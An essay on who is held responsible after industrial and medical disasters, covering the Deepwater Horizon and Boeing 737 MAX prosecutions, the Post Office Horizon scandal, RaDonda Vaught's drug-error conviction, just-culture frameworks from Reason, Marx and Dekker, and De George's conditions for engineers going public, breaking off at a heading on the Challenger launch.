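On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 men. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 crimes, including 11 counts of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress, and to pay $4 billion. The US Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter* called the agreement the largest criminal settlement in the country's history.

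On the day of the announcement, Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, said in *Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at the BP Press Conference* that the disaster resulted from "BP's culture of privileging profit over prudence." He also said, "While the company is guilty, individuals committed these crimes." He accused Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, the highest-ranking BP supervisors on the rig, of causing the deaths. They had authority over the crew that evening, but neither was senior enough to have created BP's culture.

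Prosecutors charged five people in all, four from BP and one from its contractor Halliburton.

| Person | Position | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kaluza | BP supervisor on the rig | Manslaughter, water pollution | Manslaughter charges failed; a jury acquitted him of pollution |
| Donald Vidrine | BP supervisor on the rig | Manslaughter, water pollution | Manslaughter charges failed; he pleaded guilty to pollution and got ten months' probation |
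| David Rainey | BP vice-president | Obstructing Congress, false statements | A judge dismissed the first charge; a jury acquitted him of the second |
| Kurt Mix | BP engineer | Obstructing justice | A judge threw out his conviction; he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and got six months' probation |
| Anthony Badalamenti | Halliburton manager | Destroying evidence | He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and got a year's probation |

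The manslaughter case failed in two stages. Prosecutors had brought 11 counts under an old law about deaths on ships, but the courts decided that it covered only people who help to run a vessel, not drilling supervisors. Prosecutors then dropped another 11 counts, of ordinary involuntary manslaughter, saying they could no longer meet the legal standard. ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case* describes the remaining accusation, that the two men had botched a pressure test that would have revealed the leak. Kaluza's lawyer told the jury that his client had already finished his watch and was not the one who misread the test, and other rig workers supported this account. The jury acquitted Kaluza in less than two hours.

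When BP pleaded guilty, it admitted that Kaluza and Vidrine had "negligently caused the deaths of 11 men." BP therefore has 11 manslaughter convictions based on the negligence of two men whom no court convicted of manslaughter. These outcomes don't strictly contradict each other, because the men had no say in BP's admission and weren't bound by it. But the admission was convenient for BP's senior managers, because it attributed the crime to one evening's work on the rig rather than to years of decisions on shore.

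BP's sentence did cover more than its admission. According to the US Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the court put BP on probation for five years and made it accept two outside monitors, one for process safety and one for ethics. A monitor can examine how a company plans and maintains its wells, which a trial of two supervisors would hardly have addressed.

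Three of the five cases against individuals did not concern the cause of the explosion. Prosecutors accused Rainey of understating how much oil was escaping, and Mix and Badalamenti of destroying evidence. Mix had spent the weeks after the blowout trying to stop the leak. A jury convicted him in 2013 over deleted text messages, but the judge threw out the verdict because of juror misconduct. Bangor Daily News' *Ex BP engineer cleared of obstruction in Gulf of Mexico spill* (2015) reports that the messages he later admitted deleting were mostly personal. When accepting his plea to a lesser charge, the judge said Mix had worked "assiduously to stop the flow of the well," Energy Voice reported.

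Lawyers for Kaluza and Vidrine accused the government of making them scapegoats, according to LSU Reveille. The accusation is partly fair, because nobody faced charges over the planning or budget of the well, and Kaluza spent more than three years under indictment before a jury cleared him. But if the two men ignored clear signs of danger, as BP admitted they did, they had real control over what happened that evening. David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, told the Associated Press that the responsibility lay with "the senior corporate management that created a corporate culture that promoted risk taking." He was using culture to blame people higher up, but no prosecutor had charged any particular senior manager on that basis.

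### Boeing's pilot and the Post Office

Boeing's settlement also put the blame on employees well below senior management. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. According to the agreement, senior management had not facilitated the deception.

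Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, Mark Forkner. They alleged that he learned in 2016 that engineers had extended MCAS to work at lower speeds, and hid this from the FAA. Had the FAA known, it might have required simulator training for pilots, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such training. So if Forkner did lie, the lie served a commercial aim that more senior people had set. His lawyers said that the engineers had not told him about the change and that the government had made him a scapegoat. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request, after the company agreed to a new settlement.

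The British Post Office scandal is worse, because most of the frontline workers had done nothing wrong and the Post Office itself prosecuted many of them. From 1999 it required its branch operators to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The operators' contracts made them liable for missing money, and the Post Office could bring prosecutions without going through the police. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office.

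English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Branch operators had no access to the evidence that could show a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu did. Some operators pleaded guilty to false accounting because prosecutors offered to drop a theft charge in return. An investigator who counted convictions would have concluded that hundreds of operators were dishonest, since a court had apparently confirmed it in each case. Reason's test would have pointed to the software much sooner, because the same failure kept happening to different people.

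In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions. Police have investigated people involved in the prosecutions but warned that any trials might not start until 2028, almost three decades after the first operators went to court.

### Why it is easier to charge people near the hazard

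Serious crimes usually require proof of the defendant's own state of mind. A rig supervisor sees the pressure readings, so prosecutors can show what he knew and when. An executive who cut a maintenance budget two years earlier can say, often truthfully, that nobody told him the cut had made a particular well dangerous. Garrett regards proving intent as a major obstacle even when the company cooperates by handing over its emails and making its staff available for interview.

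Delegation adds to the difficulty because executives approve general policies and leave the details to others. If a written policy tells everyone to put safety first, the executive who signed it can cite it in their defense, and prosecutors can use it against a worker who broke it. Companies also delegate the job of talking to regulators. Forkner was exposed to a fraud charge partly because his job included dealing with the FAA about pilot training. The managers who wanted to avoid simulator training did not have to make statements to the agency themselves.

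When many people each contribute a little to a disaster, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people, after a refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding. By October 2026 prosecutors were reviewing evidence on 54 people and 20 organizations, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Build £2M Replica of Grenfell Tower* (2026). In Law360 UK's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*, lawyers said the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility would make the cases hard to build. These cases would take much longer than one against a single person who pressed the wrong button.

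Companies are also hard to convict because they have no minds of their own. American federal law solves this by making a company guilty if an employee commits a crime while doing their job, so BP could be guilty of manslaughter through two rig supervisors. This rule makes companies easy to convict, but it also gives prosecutors a reason to look for a guilty employee at any level and stop when they find one.

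In *The story of corporate manslaughter*, the legal commentator David Allen Green quotes Lord Haldane, who in 1915 called a corporation "an abstraction" with neither a mind nor a body. To decide whether a company was guilty, English courts therefore traditionally looked for a "directing mind," someone so senior that their thoughts counted as the company's. In a 1971 case, a Tesco supermarket charged a customer full price for washing powder it had advertised at a discount, because the branch manager had failed to check the stock. The House of Lords held that Tesco was not guilty, because the branch manager was not its directing mind and the company had set up a proper system of supervision.

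This test was reasonable in a case about washing powder but worked badly after disasters. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The official inquiry concluded that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. But the manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990, because prosecutors could not show that any one of its directing minds was personally guilty. The inquiry's finding about the company as a whole, which today would probably mention its safety culture, did not help them. The test also favoured large companies, because more layers of management separated their directing minds from the accident.

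### Rules that reach higher

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American law, a court can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, even without proof that the manager knew about it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1975 in the case of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets. Inspectors had found rats in an Acme warehouse in Baltimore. Park said that he had delegated the matter to people he trusted, but he already knew of similar problems at another warehouse, and the Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine.

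The doctrine has occasionally led to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for the father and son who ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs had caused an outbreak of salmonella. But the doctrine applies mainly to food, medicines and some environmental offences. The federal workplace safety law has no equivalent. Under that law, even a wilful violation that kills a worker is only a misdemeanour, with a maximum of six months in prison for a first offence.

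Garrett is wary of going further in this direction because offences that require no proof of intent are easier to establish but often less worth prosecuting, since the person may not have been much at fault. The worry is reasonable, because an executive who knew nothing could become the scapegoat in place of a frontline worker. The doctrine partly addresses this by allowing a defence for managers who were powerless to prevent the violation. A frontline worker who had no control over staffing or equipment could fairly ask for the same defence.

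Garrett proposes giving prosecutors more time to bring complex cases and allowing deferred prosecution only for companies that help identify the individuals responsible. The Justice Department moved in this direction in September 2015, when it said companies would get no credit for cooperating unless they provided all relevant facts about individual misconduct. This could bring more executives to court, but it could also encourage companies to blame whichever employee they can most easily do without.

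British reform has concentrated on companies. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Failures by senior management must be a substantial part of the case, but prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty director. The first company convicted under the act, in 2011, had only eight employees, so the change did not immediately solve the problem of convicting large firms. The act punishes only organizations, so prosecutors who want to charge a director must still use the older offence of gross negligence manslaughter, or health and safety law.

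Since December 2023, a British company has also been criminally liable for fraud and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending this rule to all crimes. These changes make it easier to convict large companies, but not to imprison their managers.

### When senior people face charges

The clearest American counterexample is Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Prosecutors started with people below Blankenship, convicting a mine superintendent and a security chief who had lied to investigators. They then obtained a guilty plea from the president of a Massey subsidiary, who implicated Blankenship. In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break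 mine safety rules.

Blankenship was easier to prosecute than most chief executives because he delegated so little. He received production figures from the mine throughout the day and regular reports of its safety violations, and he recorded many of his phone calls. Prosecutors could therefore prove what he knew. Even so, the jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, and he got one year in prison, the maximum for a misdemeanour. All three men convicted before him got longer sentences. Blankenship has always said he was innocent. The case could encourage executives who want to avoid prosecution to read fewer reports, which would be bad for safety.

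Prosecutors may also find it easier to charge executives with deception than with negligence. In July 2026 Matthew Wright, a former chief executive of the British utility Southern Water, and some of his colleagues faced fraud charges. Prosecutors allege that they manipulated wastewater tests to avoid penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Southern Water CEO Charged with Faking Tests to Dodge £45m Fines* (2026). A court has yet to decide whether they did.

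On 1 December 2026, British prosecutors charged two companies and five men over the collapse of a boiler house at Didcot power station, which killed four demolition workers in February 2016. Inquisitr's *Didcot Power Station collapse* (2026) reports that both companies, Coleman and Company and Bluebell (Leeds), face four counts of corporate manslaughter. Two of the men face four counts each of gross negligence manslaughter, a third faces one, and the other two face only health and safety charges. The first hearing is due on 25 February 2027. The reports do not give the men's positions, so it is too early to say whether the case reaches executives. Prosecutors are pursuing companies and individuals together, whereas BP's and Boeing's settlements had largely separated them.

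The widest current prosecution is in Greece. On 28 February 2023 a passenger train collided head-on with a freight train near Tempi, and 57 people died. A station master in Larissa had sent the passenger train down the wrong track, but 36 people are on trial, including engineers, managers and the former head of OSE, the state railway company. This is a much broader group than at the Chernobyl trial, which left out the reactor's designers. Relatives of the dead still think the prosecution doesn't go far enough. They protested in July because executives of the train operator, Hellenic Train, faced only misdemeanour charges (Katsaros, 2026, *Δίκη για τα Τέμπη*).

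The railway's own discipline was far narrower. Litsardakis (2026), in *ΤΕΜΠΗ*, found that at least nine of the accused still worked for Greek railway bodies, some in senior or technical posts. The head of OSE had resigned the day after the crash. OSE's internal report, from August 2024, found no disciplinary offence by top executives, and some of the accused now cite it in their defence because it blames only the station master and the dead train drivers. OSE removed just two people, the station master and the head of the Larissa inspectorate. Before the crash, the inspectorate head had written repeatedly that the area was short of station masters and pointsmen, and had pleaded for more staff.

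## When is it fair to hold a frontline worker responsible?

A station master who sends a passenger train down the wrong track has made a serious mistake, even if his station is short of staff. Explaining the mistake doesn't settle whether to punish him. The main policy for deciding such cases, called "just culture", tries to separate honest error from reckless conduct. Its supporters don't want to punish people for slips that anyone could make, but they also don't want to excuse everything.

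### Reason's questions

James Reason set out an influential procedure in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book. Since an accident may involve several unsafe acts, he wants investigators to judge each one separately. They ask these questions in order:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it was sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
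2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs that impair performance? If so, they are highly culpable, though less so if they were treating an illness.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may have been reckless. If it wasn't, the fault lies more with the system.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If so, the error is blameless, although someone who makes many such errors may need training or a different job. If not, the investigator looks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience, and considers negligence only if none of these explains the error.

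The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone with similar qualifications and experience in the same position, knowing only what the person knew at the time. Reason also suggests asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not make the same mistake.

Someone can fail the substitution test and still not be to blame. Reason's example is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail crash. A properly trained technician would have done the job differently, but this one was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason attributes the error to the system.

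The test is meant to counter hindsight bias, but it works less well if the colleagues already know somebody died. It can also excuse bad habits, because a driver who skips a brake check will pass if the whole depot skips it. Asking first whether the worker broke a rule reduces this problem, but only if a rule exists.

Reason thinks that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He bases this on experience and gives no count, so the figure is no better supported than Heinrich's 88 per cent. (Both could be true, since an act can cause an accident without being anyone's fault.)

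Reason still wants organizations to punish the few who behave recklessly. Frontline workers usually know who these "cowboys" are and are also the most likely to get hurt. But he rejects the much harsher standard of the English judge Lord Denning, who ruled in 1978 that in some skilled jobs a single failure could justify dismissal because the consequences might be so serious. Reason replied that everyone in such jobs makes mistakes eventually, so employers who followed this rule would have to sack them all.

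### Marx's three classes

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, did much to bring just culture into American hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he divides human fallibility into error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. In ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, the US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices explains how employers should respond to each.

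| Class | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Swapping two digits in a dose | Console the person and redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | A chosen shortcut whose risk the person doesn't see, or thinks is justified | Skipping an identity check because the nurse knows the patient | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
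| Reckless behaviour | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Operating on a patient while drunk | Discipline |

Under this guidance, someone who knowingly breaks a rule isn't reckless unless they also recognize the danger. Reason is stricter, because he treats deliberately breaking a good procedure as possible recklessness.

Marx wants employers to judge people's choices and ignore the outcome, so that a reckless surgeon whose patient survives is treated the same as one whose patient dies. He says hospitals have often instead tolerated shortcuts until a patient was harmed, then blamed the last person to touch the patient. He also found that hospital staff have radically different views of accountability depending on whether a doctor or a nurse fails to wash their hands.

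Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) lists four classes of conduct: human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. His later version has no separate class for negligence, which usually means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. This omission matters in the case of RaDonda Vaught.

### The death of Charlene Murphey

On 26 December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was due for a scan. RaDonda Vaught, an intensive care nurse who was helping colleagues across the unit that day, went to get the drug from a computerized cabinet. The basic facts are largely undisputed, according to the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025).

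Vaught couldn't find Versed among Murphey's drugs because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override, which gave her access to many drugs not prescribed for Murphey. She typed "VE" and took the first drug that appeared, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed to breathe. (She later testified that she would have typed the whole name, but she accepted the nursing board's wording that she typed "at least" those two letters.)

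She injected it in the radiology department and left. She said another nurse had told her Murphey didn't need monitoring. Murphey died the next day.

Vaught admitted that she had not read the name on the vial. Vecuronium comes as a powder, and she had looked at the back of the vial for mixing instructions. Versed is a liquid, so having to mix the drug should have alerted her. The cap also carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. According to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022), she looked in radiology for a scanner to check the drug against the patient's wristband. The hospital had not yet introduced scanners there.

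Witnesses disagreed about how far the hospital had made overrides necessary. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses used them every day and couldn't get even a bag of fluids without one. At her trial, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution said all the nurses faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. But this dispute may matter less than it seems, because the immediate problem was the name the cabinet used for the drug. The pharmacy had already approved the Versed, and Vaught could have taken it without an override if she had searched for midazolam, its generic name.

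### Applying the tests

Vaught did at least three things that an investigator would want to judge, and the answers differ.

| Action | Reason's questions | Marx's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Using the override | Largely the system's fault, if her account of hospital practice is right | At-risk behaviour |
| Not reading the vial | Possibly negligent | Human error, or at-risk behaviour if she habitually skipped the check |
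| Leaving the patient | Probably blameless, if comparable nurses would have trusted the colleague's advice | At-risk behaviour |

The override is the easiest to excuse. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices lists non-emergency overrides among the shortcuts that experienced nurses take without thinking, and recommends coaching in response. But the cabinet displayed a warning that overrides were for urgent orders, and a hospital pharmacist, Terry Bosen, told the nursing board that the hospital expected nurses who used an override to check the drug against the order.

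Vaught's failure to read the label counts most against her. Checking the drug's name was a simple and workable precaution, and she had several chances to do it. Many nurses might have used the override, but it is harder to believe that most would have mixed the powder and given the injection without noticing the name. Reason would next look for inexperience, but Vaught had worked in the unit since 2015. That leaves possible negligence, at the edge of what he calls a grey area that needs careful judgement.

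Her defenders can reply that people often see what they expect to see. Bosen later wrote to the criminal court that limits programmed into the override could lead a nurse to pick the wrong drug in this way. A retired intensive care nurse protesting outside the court expressed a common fear: "It could have been me." That is a kind of substitution test, although protesters are not a representative sample of nurses.

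There is no sign that Vaught saw the danger and ignored it, so she wasn't reckless in Marx's sense. A hospital that followed his approach would have consoled and coached her, and changed the cabinet. Vanderbilt fired her. It also changed the cabinet so that nurses could no longer get vecuronium by override, but it left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, available that way for emergencies.

### The nurse's punishment and the hospital's

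Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, treating the override as reckless. In March 2022 the jury instead convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, the lesser charge (Walker, 2022), and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. Criminal negligence doesn't require that the defendant saw the risk, only that failing to see it was a gross departure from ordinary care. The jury therefore convicted her for roughly the kind of fault that Marx's later classes leave out, and much of the dispute over the verdict is about whether anyone should be prosecuted for inattention.

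The prosecution said the case was against one careless nurse, not the nursing profession, while the defence argued that an honest mistake should not be a crime. Murphey's son said his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but Murphey's widower wanted the maximum sentence, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. The judge found "no sustained intent to violate the law", as The Daily Beast reported, and gave Vaught three years' probation, after which the court would erase her conviction.

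The nursing board also revoked Vaught's licence in 2021 and fined her $3,000. The state health department had closed her case in October 2018 without taking action, but reopened it two months later after a new complaint about the same facts. In March 2025 the Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the revocation and refused to send Bosen's letter back to the board.

The hospital received no punishment for the error. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, the hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators after Murphey died, although the law required it to. It told the medical examiner that she had died of natural causes, without mentioning vecuronium. It reached a settlement that barred her family from discussing the death publicly. Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous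 tip.

At the trial, a state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt University Medical Center bore "a heavy burden of responsibility". According to her, a department lawyer had said the department could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence. Her inquiry had covered only Vaught. Federal officials threatened to stop the hospital's Medicare payments but dropped the threat after accepting its plan to correct the problems, NewsChannel 5 reported. In its *Plan of Correction*, the hospital stated that it admitted nothing.

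On this evidence, it was fair to find Vaught at fault for not reading the label and to keep her away from patients until she had shown she was safe. The criminal conviction is harder to justify, since she hadn't seen the danger and admitted the mistake once colleagues discovered it. Her treatment looks worse when compared with the hospital's. She missed the label in a few seconds, whereas the hospital had months to tell the regulators, and nobody seems to have put Reason's questions to the managers who could have told them.

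### Who draws the line?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just culture* (2008) that people construct culpability when they choose how to describe what happened. He therefore thinks that who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour matters more than where the line is. In his view, supporters of just culture start from the wrong question when they look for that line as if culpability were a fixed property of the act.

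Vaught's case largely supports him. The health department first decided that her conduct needed no action, then prosecuted the same conduct before the nursing board. Reason would give the decision to a "jury" of the person's peers. Marx says an organization's own culture ultimately determines what counts as reckless. In practice, this gives a lot of power to an employer who may share the blame, as BP did at Texas City.

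But disagreement between judges doesn't show that there is no right answer. Vaught had not read the label, whoever decided the case, and people can judge well or badly whether a careful nurse would have read it. Choosing fairer judges would help, but they would still need something like Reason's questions.

In *Just Culture*, Dekker proposes a restorative alternative to what he calls a retributive approach, in which an employer asks which rule someone broke, how bad the breach was and what the penalty should be. In a restorative approach, the people involved ask who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. After Murphey's death, her family needed a truthful public account, which only the hospital could give, and probably an apology. Vaught apologized to them in court more than four years later.

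This is still a form of accountability, and it can require more of managers than a disciplinary hearing does. In 2022 a team that included Dekker reported that the approach significantly improved the inclusion of those affected and the experience of the staff involved, although he was helping to evaluate his own idea. It is less clear what the approach offers when a victim's relatives say they need punishment, as Murphey's widower did.

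### The case for blame

The opposite objection is that just culture already blames people too little. On this view, if investigators explain every act by its circumstances, nobody has to answer for anything, and workers are treated like parts of a machine. Reis-Dennis (2018), in *What ‘Just Culture’ doesn't understand about just punishment*, makes this argument most carefully. He agrees that nobody deserves punishment for bad luck in a badly designed system, and limits his argument to clear recklessness and malice.

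One of Reis-Dennis's examples is a nurse who doesn't wash his hands in some rooms because he dislikes the smell of the soap. The nurse benefits from others following the rules, but doesn't do his share. He also shows contempt for his colleagues and for the patients he endangers. Reis-Dennis argues that punishment, if it expresses resentment of the wrong, restores the balance between the nurse and the people he wronged.

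Reis-Dennis's criticism applies to Marx as well as to Dekker, because Marx justifies punishment by its power to deter. If deterrence were the only aim, an employer would drop penalties that did not improve safety, however badly someone had behaved, and would have a reason to use brutal penalties if they worked. He thinks both approaches manage people instead of respecting them, as one might manage "a child, an animal or a machine". A person who did wrong might reasonably prefer being blamed to being managed in this way.

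This argument is convincing in the soap case, but it gives little support to Vaught's prosecution. She gained nothing by missing the label and showed no contempt for anyone. Reis-Dennis also accepts that punishment may depend partly on the harm done, even when the offender couldn't control it. Marx would call this a bias, but it may explain why relatives find it insulting when a hospital treats a death as a chance to learn.

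Explaining an error by the system doesn't have to excuse everyone. Somebody decided which drugs nurses could get by override and which departments would get scanners first. An investigator who stops at either the nurse or "the system" excuses those people. Their decisions may have been justified, and Reason's questions would be a fair way to find out.

### Keeping investigation apart from punishment

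Aviation has gone furthest in separating the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Prosecutors can still bring a case, but they should do so in separate proceedings. Otherwise a pilot who helps the investigators might help convict himself. Vaught had no such protection when she described her mistakes to federal inspectors by telephone in November 2018, a few months before prosecutors charged her.

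Confidential reporting is meant to catch problems before an accident. In the United States, pilots can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so the people who read the reports can't punish anyone. NASA's staff may call the pilot with questions, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous. They then remove the identifying details and destroy the original report.

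The FAA also gives pilots an incentive to report their own violations. According to *Engineering a Safety Culture*, it will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they report it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so a similar scheme for nurses would have protected Vaught if a colleague had caught the wrong vial in time, but not after Murphey died, when Vaught most needed it.

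Software companies often hold a blameless review after a service fails. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, helped popularize the practice in 2012, drawing partly on Dekker's work. The engineers involved describe what they did, saw and expected to happen, knowing that nobody will punish them for their account. If one of them deleted a live database thinking it was a spare copy, the reviewers ask why the two looked alike and why a single command could do so much damage. They then assign the repairs to named people.

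In effect, the reviewers assume that everyone would pass the substitution test. This is sensible when most failures are honest mistakes and the company can restore the data. But it gives them no way to deal with an engineer who knew the danger and didn't care, so a company needs a separate process for misconduct.

### Does fear stop people reporting?

The practical case for just culture depends on the claim that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. The claim is plausible, and figures from aviation fit it. NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, and the number of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Over two years of that period, the number of reports in the airline's two most serious risk categories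 fell by two-thirds, which suggests that the extra reports did not simply reflect more danger.

Neither the airline crews nor the American pilots were compared with a similar group, however, so better publicity or easier forms could explain part of the increase in reporting. American pilots also gain legal protection by reporting, which is a stronger incentive than simply not fearing punishment. Safety bonuses, like punishment, can discourage workers from reporting.

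More reports don't always lead to fewer accidents. In a Swedish study that Reason cites, a scheme for reporting incidents prompted more suggestions from workers but didn't significantly reduce the accident rate. When researchers trained workers to recognize critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe but no less frequent.

Nursing and medical organizations predicted that Vaught's prosecution would make nurses less open about mistakes. One travel nurse who followed the trial told KFF Health News that she would stop using overrides for anything beyond basic saline, even if that delayed a patient's care. Her reaction shows that a prosecution can change what nurses do, but not that it makes them report fewer errors. A better test would compare error reports before and after the conviction in Tennessee and in similar states. Researchers would have to count hospitals' reports to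 regulators as well as nurses' reports to hospitals, because Vaught told her colleagues what she had done but the hospital did not tell the state.

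## What do engineers and researchers owe when their organization is at fault?

Just culture tests are used to judge people whose own actions went wrong. They are less useful when an engineer does competent work, sees that the company is about to do something dangerous, and can't stop it alone. Philosophers disagree about how much that engineer is obliged to risk, and about how to divide responsibility when many people contributed to the result.

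### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* and rejected the two usual answers to it.

One way to assign responsibility for an organization's failure is to blame whoever is highest in the hierarchy, but leaders can't control everything their subordinates do, and they may even gain by accepting the blame. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that a political leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else who was responsible.

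The other answer is to blame the organization as a whole. All its members are then equally to blame or all are excused, so an engineer who fought a decision is judged no better than the manager who made it. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) does not object to fining organizations, but he objects to holding only them responsible.

Thompson prefers to hold each person responsible if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He accepts few excuses of either kind. An executive who rewards crews for finishing quickly should expect them to take risks, even without knowing which crew will do so. People who say they had no choice usually had choices but disliked all of them. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Nobody may be responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but whoever decided to skip a precaution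 while drilling the well is responsible for that decision.

Even so, the harm may be far greater than the individual faults combined. Thompson therefore wants organizations to name overseers in advance, who would look for structural faults and either correct them or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame. He criticizes the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for being too vague about responsibility. It blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it.

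An overseer who can only recommend changes could easily become a scapegoat when managers ignore the recommendations. Thompson requires overseers to be independent and well informed, but they would also need some control over money. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, doubt that the underlying problem is so severe and think other philosophers have found gaps in individual responsibility too quickly.

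### When an engineer may speak out, and when an engineer must

Thompson wrote about officials who make decisions, but engineers often only advise. In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George considered their duties in a paper on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. The year before, an Indiana jury had acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a crash that killed three teenagers. De George thought that people were starting to expect engineers to be moral heroes, and that it isn't usually an engineer's job to decide how much risk is acceptable.

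Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, a university handout, reproduces the rule of thumb that De George proposed. Engineers may go public about a dangerous product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. they have told their superiors
3. they have got no satisfaction and have tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors

They have a duty to go public only if, in addition:

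4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm

De George had reasons to be cautious. An engineer who sees one part of a product may be wrong about the whole, and a false alarm can ruin a safe product. Engineers who speak out also suffer greatly for it. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, the engineer Roger Boisjoly reports research that found that whistleblowers all try their own chain of command first, and that their organizations all punish them once they go outside it. It is hard to believe that this is true in every case, but Boisjoly did try his own chain of command first, and he was punished after he went outside it.

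Critics think the conditions excuse too many people. In *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, a case study first published in 1989, Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican (2020) side with Hart Mankin, who had replied to De George in the same journal. (The first author is Russell Boisjoly, a finance professor, not the engineer Roger Boisjoly.) They argue that working in a large organization increases a person's obligations, because the organization magnifies the consequences of each person's actions.

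The third condition has a different weakness, which is that well-connected employees can meet it more easily. An operator at Texas City had little chance of a hearing from BP's board in London, so the rule would let a better-connected engineer speak out sooner. De George doesn't claim that speaking out is wrong whenever the conditions are unmet, but he gives no guidance for someone who can't reach the board.

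### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

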